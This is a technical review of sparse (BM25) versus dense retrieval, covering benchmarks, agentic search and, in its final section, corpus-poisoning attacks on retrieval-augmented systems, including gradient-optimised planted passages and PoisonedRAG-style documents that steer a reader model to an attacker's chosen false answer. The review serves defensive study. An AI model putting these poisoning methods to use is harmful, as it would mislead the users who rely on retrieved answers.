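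Limited capacity can still matter for other tasks. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of search tasks for which single vectors must be exponentially large, while sets of vectors can stay reasonably small. Since 2k + 1 dimensions are always enough when each query has at most k relevant documents, some queries in these tasks must have enormously many. On ANDOR, the paper's benchmark, single-vector models did poorly and improved only slightly with training, while models with several vectors per text improved substantially.

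### Recovering terms from a dense retriever

If training explains the failure on LIMIT, the useful information could be missing from the network, or the network could lose it when it reduces a text to one vector. *Latent Terms* (Clavié, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence for the second possibility.

Their method uses the vectors that a dense retriever computes for each token before it combines them. A second, much smaller network called a sparse autoencoder converts each token's vector into a list of 32,768 numbers, of which only 16 are non-zero. It learns by reconstructing the original vector from the list, without queries or relevance labels. Each position in the list then serves as a "term". The system adds up each term's values over a document, takes the square root of the sum and uses the result as the term frequency in BM25.

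Many of these terms have a recognisable meaning. One matches the word "bridge", another matches both "buy" and "purchase", and another matches the general subject of software development. When Clavié and colleagues had a language model classify the terms, about a third matched particular words, a tenth matched a narrow idea, and most of the others matched a broad topic. The terms also have roughly the same mix of common and rare as ordinary words do, which BM25 needs because it weights terms by rarity.

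| Retriever | LIMIT recall@20, normal scoring | LIMIT recall@20, Latent Terms | BEIR nDCG@10, normal scoring | BEIR nDCG@10, Latent Terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 0.027 | 0.510 | 0.415 | 0.474 |
| Nomic | – | – | 0.521 | 0.526 |
| GTE-ModernColBERT | 0.857 | 0.832 | 0.547 | 0.500 |

BM25 on the original words scored 0.949 on LIMIT and 0.419 on BEIR. The method raised Contriever's recall on LIMIT about 19-fold without changing the retriever. It also raised Contriever's BEIR average by nearly six points, but it barely helped Nomic, a stronger single-vector model, and made GTE-ModernColBERT worse. A BERT model with no retrieval training scored only 0.245 on BEIR with the same method, so much of the useful information comes from retrieval training.

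Clavié and colleagues conclude that the limit of single-vector retrievers lies in how they score texts. Their results support a slightly broader claim, that Contriever's network captures many details that its final ranking doesn't use. Contriever normally averages its token vectors into one vector and then takes a dot product. Latent Terms replaces both steps, so the experiment can't show which one loses the information. Latent Terms also represents each text with 32,768 possible terms instead of 768 numbers, so the comparison doesn't hold the number of dimensions constant.

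### Shortcuts that dense retrievers learn

Dense retrievers may also rank passages higher for reasons that have little to do with the answer. Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, tested this with pairs of documents that differed in one respect. Their dataset marks which sentence of a Wikipedia article states a given fact, so they could move, shorten or replace text around that sentence. Each test had 250 queries.

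All of the dense retrievers in the main experiments, including Contriever and the stronger Dragon+, shared four preferences:

- They gave a document a higher score when the sentence with the answer came first than when it came later.
- They scored that sentence higher by itself than with the rest of the article after it.
- They preferred extra sentences that repeated the name in the question to extra sentences that didn't.
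- They preferred a document that used the same form of a name as the question, such as "US" in both, to one that used "United States".

These differences were highly consistent across the queries. But the statistical tests measure how reliable a preference is, not how many places a passage would lose in a real ranking. Some of the preferences are reasonable, because a short passage that contains the answer is often more useful than a long one.

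The preferences become harmful when they outweigh the presence of an answer. Fayyaz and colleagues combined several of them in a test that paired a misleading document with one containing the answer. The misleading document repeated the name twice and added a sentence that mentioned it without giving the answer. The other document had four unrelated sentences before the answer and four after. Contriever ranked the document with the answer higher in 0.4% of cases, and Dragon+ did so in 1.2%. Two other kinds of model did only slightly better. ColBERTv2, which uses late interaction, reached 7.6%, and ReasonIR, which has eight billion parameters, reached 8.0%.

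This test shows a serious weakness, but BM25 shares much of it because it also favors repetition and short passages. At BM25's usual settings, in a passage of average length, three mentions of a name score 1.46 times as much as one, and the misleading document's short length would widen the gap. BM25 would probably also rank the misleading document higher, unless the sentence with the answer shared another rare word with the question. BM25 also favors exact wording more strongly than any dense retriever does.

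The clearest difference between the two is how an answer's position in a document affects retrieval. BM25 scores a match in the last sentence the same as one in the first. Dense retrievers favor early text, so they are more likely to miss an answer near the end of a long document. Fayyaz and colleagues cite earlier work which found that this bias arises when models first learn to match pieces of text and grows stronger with training on MS MARCO. Splitting documents into short passages should help, because no answer is then far from the start of its passage.

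## Whether better retrieval gives better answers

Missing a passage matters to the user only if it changes the answer. The reader model may fail to use a good passage, or it may find the same fact elsewhere. Tests that change only the retriever suggest that better retrieval usually improves answers, but by less than the retrieval scores would imply. For agents that write their own queries, the search and reading tools can matter as much as the choice between sparse and dense retrieval.

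### The same reader with BM25 and with DPR

Karpukhin and colleagues tested the final answers as well as retrieval. Their reader was another BERT network, which received up to 100 passages. It scored each passage for how likely it was to contain the answer, then copied the best phrase from the highest-scoring one. An answer counted as correct only if it matched a reference answer, apart from minor differences in form. The first three columns of figures give the percentage of correct answers, with a separate DPR model for each dataset. The last three give DPR's lead over BM25 in percentage points.

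| Dataset | BM25 | DPR | Both | Lead in answers | Lead in top-20 accuracy | Lead in top-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 32.6 | 41.5 | 39.0 | 8.9 | 19.3 | 11.7 |
| TriviaQA | 52.4 | 56.8 | 57.0 | 4.4 | 12.5 | 8.3 |
| WebQuestions | 29.9 | 34.6 | 35.2 | 4.7 | 18.2 | 10.3 |
| CuratedTREC | 24.9 | 25.9 | 28.0 | 1.0 | 8.9 | 5.0 |
| SQuAD | 38.1 | 29.8 | 36.7 | −8.3 | −5.6 | −2.8 |

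The better retriever gave better answers on every dataset, including SQuAD, where BM25 was ahead. On the other four, DPR's lead in answer accuracy was less than half its lead in top-20 retrieval accuracy. The reader accounts for much of this difference. On Natural Questions, with either retriever, it answered correctly only a little over half as many questions as had an answer in the top 20, which would roughly halve the gap between the retrievers.

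The comparison has two weaknesses. The reader model had the same design throughout, but the researchers trained it separately on each retriever's passages. Their BM25 baseline was also too weak, especially on TriviaQA, so DPR's 4.4-point lead in answer accuracy there might not hold against a proper one.

The reader's training sometimes mattered more than the retriever. When Karpukhin and colleagues switched to the DPR trained on four datasets, top-20 accuracy on CuratedTREC rose by 9.3 points, but correct answers rose by 23.5 points, from 25.9% to 49.4%. They had also initialized the reader with weights trained on Natural Questions, which probably explains most of the gain in correct answers.

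### Predicting the next words

*In-Context Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (Ram, Levine and colleagues, 2023) tested how well a language model predicted the next words of a text with a retrieved passage placed in front of it. The results favoured BM25, but they measured word prediction rather than the quality of answers. The measure was perplexity, where lower is better. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between 20 equally likely words.

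One retrieval-augmented system searched again every four tokens, using the most recent text as the query. On Wikipedia articles, BM25 clearly beat three dense retrievers: Contriever, Spider and an averaged BERT vector. BM25 lowered the perplexity of the smallest GPT-2 model from 37.5 to 29.6. With BM25, a GPT-2 model with 345 million parameters slightly outperformed a 762-million-parameter model without retrieval.

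None of the three dense retrievers was trained on labelled questions, and the comparison did not include DPR. Ram and colleagues used DPR only in a separate question-answering test, where two passages it retrieved raised LLaMA-13B's accuracy on Natural Questions from 12.0% to 31.0%. They did not try BM25 in that test.

Shared wording also helps more with predicting text than with answering questions. A passage that repeats the same names and phrases helps a model predict the next word even if it doesn't answer a question. *Surface-Based Retrieval Reduces Perplexity of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2023) supports this explanation. Its model had a perplexity of 14.00 without retrieval, 10.87 with dense retrieval and 8.95 with BM25.

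### A collection that grows to half a million documents

The strongest recent evidence for BM25 comes from *BM25 Wins at Scale* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, July 2026). The researchers asked the same 500 questions of a document collection as they enlarged it in stages. The documents belong to a fictional technology company and include emails, chat threads, support tickets and meeting transcripts.

The smallest collection had 1,144 documents. It contained every document needed for the answers, plus 326 "traps" about the right subject but with the wrong version, date or decision. It also had 99 documents that seemed to answer questions the collection could not answer. The researchers then built 27 larger collections, up to 511,959 documents, by repeatedly adding about 25% more documents to the previous collection. The questions and the evidence stayed the same, so any fall in the score came from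 the added documents.

The comparison covered three main ways of finding evidence. BM25 and a dense retriever each returned five passages of up to 1,200 tokens. The third method was an agent with no index, which could list folders, search files for an exact string and read the start of a file, using up to 80 model calls per question. One language model, Qwen3.6-27B, wrote all the answers and controlled the agent. A judge model scored each answer by the share of required facts it contained, but gave zero to any answer that was wrong overall.

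| Documents | BM25 | File-searching agent | Dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,144 | 74.7 | 77.4 | 58.1 |
| 2,254 | 71.4 | 75.4 | 55.7 |
| 6,980 | 70.1 | 69.9 | 51.0 |
| 42,587 | 61.2 | 58.9 | 40.7 |
| 131,876 | 55.2 | 50.9 | 36.0 |
| 511,959 | 50.5 | 30.7 | 29.9 |

The title refers to the comparison between BM25 and the agent. The agent was slightly ahead of BM25 in small collections and 20 points behind in the largest. BM25 already led the dense retriever by 16.6 points at the smallest size, and that lead grew only to 20.6 points. Collection size therefore explains little of the gap between sparse and dense retrieval in this study.

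Wang and colleagues also tested four systems that first build a graph of the people, products and other things named in the documents. The best of them scored 41.0 on 131,876 documents, above the dense retriever but 14 points below BM25. None of the four had an index of the full collection.

The agent failed mainly because it could not find the documents. Its search tool showed at most 30 matching files and did not rank them, so a useful file was easy to miss in a large collection. To test this explanation, the researchers replaced the file tools with BM25 search for a subset of 150 questions. They kept the same model and call limit, and required the agent's first search to use the original question.

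| System | Score, 1,144 documents | Score, 511,959 documents | Relevant documents found, full size | Model calls per question, full size | Tokens per question, full size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One BM25 search | 81.3 | 54.8 | 65.6% | 1 | 5,800 |
| Agent with file tools | 87.1 | 36.9 | 36.8% | 36 | 895,000 |
| Agent with BM25 | 90.1 | 69.4 | 72.4% | 6 | 101,000 |

BM25 search nearly doubled the agent's score on the full collection and cut its token use by almost 90%. The agent then scored about 15 points higher than a single BM25 search, so its extra searching and reading helped once it had a ranked list to start from. The experiment shows that an agent needs ranked search in a large collection, but not that the ranking has to come from BM25, because the agent never had a dense retriever to use.

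### How far the company result applies

The dense retriever was Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, a small model. In a different test of web research, described below, the eight-billion-parameter version found more than twice as much evidence in its top five results, so a larger model might have narrowed the 20-point gap considerably.

The questions also suited BM25 because, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, they contain precise terms to match. The benchmark's developers produced many of the questions from the documents, a method that also helped BM25 on SQuAD. A real company's staff might ask vaguer questions, and its files would be less uniform than an invented company's.

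For each question, BM25 supplied its top ten documents, and the dense retriever supplied ten more, but only by reordering a BM25 shortlist. A language model then picked out the misleading ones to use as traps. This procedure determined which documents were in the small collections, but it can't explain the scores at 511,959 documents, because the full collection contains every document regardless of how the traps were chosen.

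The researchers ran two further checks, each with about 150 questions. In one they reworded the questions, and in the other they gave the reader ten passages instead of five.

| Check | Documents | BM25 | File-searching agent | Dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded questions | 1,144 | 63.9 | 73.3 | 51.8 |
| Reworded questions | 2,254 | 60.1 | 67.2 | 49.9 |
| Ten passages | 1,144 | 83.0 | – | 70.0 |
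| Ten passages | 2,254 | 81.9 | – | 66.5 |

BM25 stayed at least ten points ahead of the dense retriever on the reworded questions, so its advantage did not depend only on the original wording. But the reworded questions probably kept their product names and version numbers, the terms that help BM25 most. Both checks also covered only the two smallest collections. The agent led BM25 by seven to nine points on the reworded questions, perhaps because it could try other words when a search failed.

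### Where dense retrieval helped agents more

*BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) gives the opposite result. Its benchmark has 830 hard research questions and about 100,000 web pages. Each question combines several obscure clues, so the agent usually has to search many times. Each search returned the first 512 tokens of five pages. The table covers six of the agents tested, all built on models from 2025, and gives the percentage of questions each answered correctly.

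| Agent | BM25 | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Searches per question, BM25 | Searches per question, dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9 | 70.1 | 23.2 | 21.7 |
| o3 | 49.3 | 63.5 | 25.9 | 24.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B, high effort | 28.7 | 42.9 | 19.5 | 18.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5 | 36.1 | 11.2 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6 | 35.4 | 10.4 | 8.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.5 | 10.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Every agent did better with the dense retriever, and the two strongest gained about 14 points. The potential gain from better retrieval is much larger. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 all the relevant pages and nothing else, it answered 93.5% of the questions.

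*Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) reports that agents gave a correct answer only 2.2% of the time when they had not retrieved a document containing it. Differences in what the agents retrieved accounted for 56–60% of the stronger agents' advantage over gpt-oss-120b.

However, Meng and colleagues found that BM25's default settings work badly on whole web pages, so the BM25 results on BrowseComp-Plus are too low. In *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini*, Hsu, Yang and Lin (2026) changed the settings and the agent's tools. Each BM25 search fetched 1,000 pages but showed the agent only five excerpts, and the agent could then look further down the list or open a page.

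With this system, GPT-5 answered 74.6% of the questions correctly. Under the same judge, the original systems scored 58.3% with BM25 and 73.0% with the dense retriever. The newer GPT-5.5 reached 83.1%. A well-configured BM25 can therefore support a strong research agent. The new tools might also have raised the dense retriever's score, but Hsu and colleagues did not test that combination.

Dense retrieval can also improve when developers train it for agents. *AgentIR* describes a retriever that reads the agent's reasoning along with its query. An agent called Tongyi-DR correctly answered 34.0% of the BrowseComp-Plus questions with BM25, 48.7% with a general-purpose dense retriever, and 68.1% with the specially trained one.

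BM25 also did better at finding specific scientific papers. In *SAGE*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested an agent called DR Tulu with three retrievers. When the agent had to identify one paper from several clues, it succeeded on 81.2% of questions with BM25, 63.0% with the dense retriever GTE-Qwen2 and 49.3% with ReasonIR. Hu and colleagues attribute BM25's advantage to the agent's queries, which were mostly strings of keywords. On broader questions with many relevant papers, GTE-Qwen2 was slightly ahead, finding 33.0% of the relevant material to BM25's 30.7%.

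### How query rewriting narrows the gap

An agent can make up for some of BM25's weaknesses by changing the query. In the earlier example about how long cats live, BM25 missed the passage on a feline's lifespan. If the first results are poor, an agent can use its language model to come up with synonyms and search again for "feline lifespan". BM25 then matches both words.

BrowseComp-Plus shows how large this effect can be. The table gives the share of evidence pages found by one search with the original question and by all of GPT-5's searches together.

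| Retriever | Top 5, original question | Top 100, original question | All of GPT-5's searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 1.2% | 4.7% | 61.7% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 14.5% | 47.7% | 79.0% |

With the original question, the dense retriever found about ten times as much evidence as BM25. When GPT-5 wrote its own queries, the dense retriever found only 1.3 times as much. Most of the improvement must come from better queries rather than more results, since GPT-5's 23 BM25 searches returned at most about 116 pages, not many more than the 100 in the middle column.

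Tang and colleagues report that rewriting the query helps most when the question and the evidence are worded very differently. But the rewritten query can include an invented detail, and the retriever will match passages to it whether or not the collection supports it.

Some agents find little by searching again. *ITER* (2026) analyses more than 26,000 agent runs in which each search returned ten documents. On average, 7.6 were new in the second search, but only 3.9 from the eighth search onwards. *ScholarCatalyst* (2026), a benchmark for finding papers that inspire new research, reports that the retriever's top 100 included 70% of the relevant papers and that the agents found almost none of the other 30%.

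Larger changes to the query seem to work better than small ones. *Bridging Static and Agentic RAG for Taiwanese Historical Question Answering* (2026) compares an agent with a system that searches only once. The agent's successive queries shared fewer words on questions where it beat the other system than on questions where it lost. For 18 of the 120 questions, the agent missed the relevant document in its first round of searching but found it in a later round.

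Agents do not seem to adapt their queries to the retriever. *A Picture of Agentic Search* (2026) reports the same query-rewriting patterns with every retriever tested. An agent that habitually writes keyword queries may therefore give BM25 an advantage, even when a full sentence would get better results from a dense retriever.

### Agents that search the raw text

Some agents search the files directly instead of using a retriever. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Similarity*, call this direct corpus interaction. The agent uses ordinary command-line tools to find exact strings, combine conditions and read the lines around a match. For example, it could list every page that contains both a surname and a year, then read only the sentences that mention them.

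On BrowseComp-Plus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 69.0% of the questions with Qwen3-Embedding-8B and 80.0% with command-line tools. The cost of the whole test fell from $1,440 to $1,016. A smaller model, GPT-5.4 nano, gained even more on a sample of 100 questions:

| Search method | Correct answers | Questions with at least one answer page found | Average share of answer pages found |
|---|---|---|---|
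| BM25 | 32% | 63% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 45% | 74% | 56.7% |
| Command-line tools | 73% | 70% | 28.0% |

The agent with command-line tools found the smallest share of the answer pages but gave the most correct answers. One good page was often enough if the agent could search within it and check the details. Retrieval scores that count documents can therefore be misleading when they don't measure how the agent reads them.

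Part of the gain may come from reading more of each page. The standard BrowseComp-Plus set-up, which Li and colleagues used for the agents with retrievers, shows only the first 512 tokens. When Chen and colleagues let GPT-4.1 open whole pages, its accuracy with the dense retriever rose from 35.4% to 43.6%. The agents with and without retrievers also ran in different software. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the effect of removing the retriever.

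The advantage did not last as the collection grew. When the collection doubled from 100,000 to 200,000 pages, the Claude agent's accuracy on a sample of 100 questions fell by 13.6 points, and its average number of tool calls rose from 38.5 to 86.9. With 400,000 pages, accuracy was 37.5%, and 20 runs reached the limit on tool calls. This is consistent with Wang and colleagues' finding that an agent without ranked search struggles in a large collection.

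### Plausible but wrong passages

A retriever can also harm the answer by returning a passage that looks right but is wrong. Suppose two editions of a repair manual give different pressures for the same pump. The two passages share most of their words and have nearly the same meaning, so either BM25 or a dense retriever could rank the old edition first. If the reader model receives only that edition, nothing in its input shows that the figure is out of date. Top-k accuracy does not measure this risk, because it counts a list with one correct passage and four misleading ones as a success.

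Wang and colleagues suggest that BM25 did well partly because matching exact terms helped it avoid such traps, which were close in meaning to the right documents. This is plausible for a question that names a version or a date. But many of the candidate traps came from BM25's own top results, so it can clearly retrieve traps too.

A model may not use the right documents even when it has them. Li and colleagues examined 176 questions that Claude answered correctly with command-line tools but incorrectly with the dense retriever. For 59 of them, the retriever had returned every page containing the answer. By contrast, GPT-4.1 seldom failed when Chen and colleagues gave it only relevant pages. Irrelevant pages, the cut-off excerpts and the length of the search may each explain part of the difference.

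A misleading passage can do more damage to an agent than to a system that searches once, because it can influence the agent's later searches. In one of the Taiwanese history questions, the agent moved from a good line of search to plausible but incorrect evidence. It scored 2.00, while the single-search system scored 4.75. *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026) describes a similar problem: a retriever kept returning the same group of passages on a related topic even after the agent greatly changed its query. When no relevant passage appeared, the model made up a plausible answer from what it had.

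The safest response to poor evidence is to decline to answer. In Wang and colleagues' test, systems that searched once usually declined when the collection didn't contain the answer. The file-searching agent was more likely to keep searching and then give an answer that the documents didn't support.

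## Planted documents: which retriever lets them in

An attacker can plant misleading documents in a collection so that the retriever will return them, which security researchers call corpus poisoning. Which retriever resists this better depends mainly on what the attacker knows about users' questions. When attackers had not seen the questions, one dense retriever returned their passages almost every time, while BM25 never did. When they knew the question, they needed only a few planted documents to succeed against both.

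### What the attacker can write and know

In the usual threat model, the attacker can add a small number of documents but can't change the user's question, the retriever or the reader model. Tampering with the retriever or reading its stored index would be a different kind of attack. Many collections include text from outsiders, such as wiki pages, forum posts and product reviews, and an employee could add a file to a private one. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that attackers could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. Most of the experiments described here needed a far smaller share of the collection.

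Universal poisoning targets many questions the attacker has not seen. The attacker might want to show people a slogan whatever they ask, or to fill the results with junk. Query-targeted poisoning targets one question the attacker knows or can guess, such as which brand of car seat is safest.

The attacker may also have a copy of the retriever. This is realistic for dense retrieval because many systems use embedding models that anyone can download. BM25's formula is public, so only the collection's word counts and the chosen settings may be secret.

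Most studies report an attack success rate, the share of queries for which at least one planted document reaches the top k. A high rate doesn't mean the reader model gives a wrong answer, because it may not use the planted text.

### Passages planted for unseen questions

A dense retriever is open to universal poisoning because an attacker with a copy of the model can adapt the calculation used to train it. Training involves calculating how a small change to each weight would affect the similarity score. The attacker can calculate how changes to a passage's text would affect that score, and so find wording that scores higher. The wording does not have to make sense, because the encoder produces a vector for any string of tokens. Similar questions have similar vectors, so a passage that scores well on a group of sample questions will often score well on others like them.

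Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, tested this on the 2.68 million passages of BEIR's Natural Questions. They used the training questions to generate 50-token passages, then counted the unseen test questions for which the retriever returned at least one of them. Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025), in *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*, reran the code and also tried a faster version. The table gives top-20 attack success rates, as percentages, with 50 planted passages.

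| Retriever | Original result | Replication | Faster version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 99.4 | 99.2 | 99.4 |
| Contriever, fine-tuned on MS MARCO | 80.9 | 96.0 | 95.4 |
| ANCE | 34.3 | 34.5 | 43.4 |
| DPR, trained on several datasets | 28.3 | 24.4 | 31.5 |
| DPR, trained on Natural Questions | 18.8 | 7.0 | 12.0 |
| BM25 | 0 | – | – |

The replication confirms the overall pattern, although some figures changed considerably. With the original Contriever, a single passage reached the top 20 for 84.2% of questions. DPR was much harder to attack, but its resistance depended on the number of passages. With 500 passages, less than 0.02% of the collection, Zhong and colleagues succeeded on at least half of the test questions for every single-vector dense retriever they tried. The attack also had a 20.1% success rate against ColBERT, a late-interaction model, using 50 longer passages.

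The passages produced from Natural Questions also worked on other subjects. With Contriever, they reached the top 20 for 94.1% of the financial questions in FiQA and 69.6% of the queries in ArguAna. The attack still worked, though less often, when the planted text had to carry a message. Ten passages that all began with the same conspiracy slogan reached 59.6% of Natural Questions queries, compared with 98.1% for ten unrestricted passages.

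### Why BM25 resisted

Most of a passage's BM25 score comes from the query's rare words, and an attacker who doesn't know the question can't include those except by luck. In the repair-manual example, a planted passage would get the 8.29 points for "E4127" only if its author knew that someone would search for that code. Common words are easy to guess but add few points, and saturation limits the benefit of repeating them.

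Zhong and colleagues tried to optimise passages against BM25. Their search produced passages that repeated one word, such as "what", 50 times, and none reached the top 20 for any test question. The passages optimised for Contriever also failed completely against BM25.

The 0% result probably overstates BM25's safety, because the planted passages cannot have been the best possible ones. With k₁ = 0.9 and a passage of average length, the fiftieth copy of a word adds less than a thousandth of the word's IDF to the score. The first copy of a different word adds that word's full IDF for every question containing it. Replacing some copies of "what" with other words from the sample questions would therefore have raised the average score. A better attack might reach the top 20 for some groups of questions that share a distinctive subject word. The attacker would still have to guess the words, which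 isn't necessary when attacking a dense retriever.

### Why Contriever is so easy to fool

All the retrievers in these tests except BM25 and ColBERT score a passage by the dot product of two vectors, one for the question and one for the passage. The dot product depends on the length of the passage's vector as well as its direction, so a very long vector can score highly even if its direction only roughly matches that of the question's vector. Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas found that on ArguAna, Contriever's vectors had an average length of 1.69 for normal passages and 8.51 for planted ones.

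If a planted passage's vector is five times as long as a normal passage's, it needs a cosine similarity to the query of only 0.20 to match the score of a normal passage that points in exactly the same direction as the query. For Dragon+, a more resistant dense retriever, the average length was 65.65 for normal passages and 70.87 for planted ones, so a planted passage would need a cosine similarity of 0.93. Length is a plausible reason for Contriever's weakness, but the researchers call this an intuition and did not test it by changing the scoring method.

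Scoring by cosine similarity would remove the advantage of length, although it worked less well for DPR.

Contriever was vulnerable even to an attacker who had not seen users' questions. In another test, Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas optimised the planted text against passages from the collection instead of sample questions. They added passages equal to 0.01% of the collection, about one for ArguAna and six for FiQA. On both datasets, the planted passages reached the top 20 for more than 80% of queries with either version of Contriever. The same attack had very little effect on DPR and Dragon+.

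### Newer embedders

In 2026, Li and colleagues ran the faster attack on the newer retrievers from their robustness study. The table gives the top-20 attack success rates, as percentages, with 50 planted documents.

| Retriever | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTE-Qwen2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ReasonIR | 3.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Qwen3 | 5.2 | 0.3 | 11.0 |
| ReasonEmbed | 11.9 | 10.1 | 24.1 |
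| Linq | 14.8 | 0.7 | 43.8 |
| DIVER | 20.7 | 8.4 | 13.5 |
| BGE-M3 | 21.2 | 6.1 | 55.0 |
| Contriever | 94.8 | 89.3 | 99.5 |

The newer models are much safer than Contriever, and GTE-Qwen2 matched BM25's 0% on Natural Questions. But an average over models would mislead, because the attack's success rate on HotpotQA ranges from 0% to 55% even without Contriever. Linq looked almost immune on MS MARCO but failed on more than two fifths of HotpotQA's questions. Developers would need to test their chosen model on the kinds of questions their users ask.

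Larger retrievers may resist planted documents better. Within the Qwen3 family, the attack success rate on HotpotQA fell from 25.1% for the 0.6-billion-parameter model to 11.0% for the 8-billion-parameter one. However, ReasonEmbed is built on a Qwen3 model and did worse than Qwen3 on all three datasets, so size is not the only factor.

Nobody has explained GTE-Qwen2's result, and its developers have not published the details of its training. The model lets every token draw on the whole text, so Li and colleagues gave a small Qwen3 model the same ability and trained it further, but its robustness did not consistently improve. The 0% figure also covers only one attack method, with at most 50 planted documents. The attack success rate against DPR rose from 18.8% to at least half when the attacker planted 500.

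Attackers usually need a copy of the exact retriever. When Li and colleagues planted documents made for one model in a system that used another, the success rate was below 1% for every pair of models. Keeping the embedding model secret would therefore protect a system, at least from this simple method. An attacker might do better by first training a model to imitate the secret one, but the researchers did not test this.

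Universal passages may also have little effect on the final answer. Zou and colleagues planted five of these nonsense passages for each of 100 Natural Questions queries. The passages filled nearly all of the five places in the reader model's prompt, but the model gave the attacker's chosen answer only 1% of the time. That figure does not count questions the model could no longer answer because the nonsense had pushed out the real evidence.

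### Documents planted for a known question

BM25 loses its advantage when the attacker knows the question. The attacker no longer has to guess the rare words, and a short document containing all the question's words will get a high BM25 score. It will usually get a high dense score too, because its meaning is close to the question's.

Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026) made the most direct comparison of the two kinds of retriever in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*. They tested one query at a time, planting five documents for each that echoed the query and added some unrelated text. They used two BEIR datasets, SciFact (scientific claims to check) and NFCorpus (medical questions). The dense retriever was BGE-small, which has 33 million parameters.

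| Dataset | Retriever | nDCG@10 before | nDCG@10 after | Queries with a planted document in the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | BM25 | 0.662 | 0.255 | 100% |
| SciFact | BGE-small | 0.713 | 0.271 | 100% |
| NFCorpus | BM25 | 0.308 | 0.181 | 87.6% |
| NFCorpus | BGE-small | 0.345 | 0.205 | 98.8% |

Both retrievers lost about 62% of their nDCG@10 on SciFact and about 41% on NFCorpus. BM25's only advantage here is that it kept planted documents out of the top ten for about one in eight NFCorpus queries. Without the unrelated text, BGE-small's nDCG@10 on NFCorpus fell further, to 0.137.

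The real evidence can remain in the top ten despite these losses. If five planted documents push a relevant document from first place to sixth, the query's nDCG@10 falls from 1 to 0.356. On SciFact, BM25's top ten still included a relevant document for 74% of queries, down from 80%. A reader model given ten documents would often get both the evidence and the planted text, but one given five might get only the planted text.

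The two collections are small, with 5,183 and 3,633 documents, and BGE-small is the only modern dense retriever in the study. A larger collection probably would not do much to keep planted documents out, because few ordinary documents match a question as closely as a planted one written for it.

### What PoisonedRAG tested

PoisonedRAG is the best-known query-targeted attack. Its results are sometimes hard to compare with those above because the attack counts as successful only if the reader model gives the false answer the attacker chose. With five planted texts per question, Zou and colleagues succeeded on 97% of 100 questions from Natural Questions, 99% from HotpotQA and 91% from MS MARCO. The reader was PaLM 2, a language model from Google, and the collections had between 2.7 and 8.8 million texts.

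The experiments used Contriever, a version of Contriever fine-tuned on MS MARCO, and ANCE. All three are dense retrievers, so the results are not evidence that BM25 would have been safer. The stress test on SciFact suggests that BM25 would have been no better at keeping the planted documents out.

Keeping the embedding model secret gives almost no protection against this kind of attack. On Natural Questions, attackers without access to the model filled 96% of the reader's five passage slots with planted text, and attackers with full access filled all of them. Both attacks succeeded 97% of the time.

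The set-up favoured the attacker in one respect, because the attacker planted five texts and the reader received only five, so the reader usually received no genuine evidence. A system that used 20 passages would normally include some genuine ones, although the reader would still have to choose between them and the planted texts.

### When the attacker knows only part of the question

An attacker can often guess a question's subject without knowing its wording. Sung and colleagues tested this by giving the attacker only two or four random words from each query. The retriever combined BM25 with latent semantic analysis, an early dense method.

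On 162 long SciFact queries, five documents based on two of the query's words, on average about 20% of its useful terms, reached the top ten for 39.5% of queries. With four words, about 40% of the terms, the rate was 89.5%. The researchers report no long-query results for this test with BGE-small or BM25 alone, so it can't show which kind of retriever requires the attacker to know more.

Short queries are easier to guess completely. NFCorpus queries average only 2.5 useful terms, and for more than half of them, two words gave the attacker the whole query. Universal and query-targeted poisoning are therefore two ends of a range, and BM25 would resist universal poisoning less as the attacker learned more of the words people search for.

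### Whether a hybrid keeps planted documents out

A hybrid retriever might resist attacks better than a dense retriever alone, because text optimised for an embedding model often lacks the query's exact words. BM25 then gives that text a low score, which can keep it out of the merged top results. In *Semantic Chameleon*, Thornton (2026) tested this idea with an attack that uses two planted documents and works only if the retriever returns both.

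The main test had 50 attacks on a collection of 67,941 computer security posts. With dense retrieval alone, both documents reached the top five in 19 attacks (38%). With a hybrid that summed normalised scores, they never both did, whether the dense score had a weight of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7.

Thornton then optimised the documents for both parts of the hybrid and reported success rates of 20% to 44%. These rates are not comparable with the 38% because they use a stricter definition of success, which required both documents to appear for the target query and stay hidden for most harmless ones. The table lists the two measures separately.

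| Collection | Attack aimed at | Retriever | Both documents retrieved | Both retrieved and mostly hidden otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67,941 security posts | Dense only | Dense | 38% | 6% |
| 67,941 security posts | Dense only | Hybrid | 0% | 0% |
| 2,000 security posts | Dense and BM25 | Hybrid | 100% | 20–44% |
| 2,000 Wikipedia articles | Dense only | Dense | 100% | 0% |
| 2,000 Wikipedia articles | Dense only | Hybrid | 100% | 0% |

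On the simpler measure, the attack on both parts succeeded every time. The smaller collection may have made this easier, since the planted documents had far fewer competitors. The hybrid blocked an attacker who ignored BM25, but there is no good evidence that it would stop one who accounted for it.

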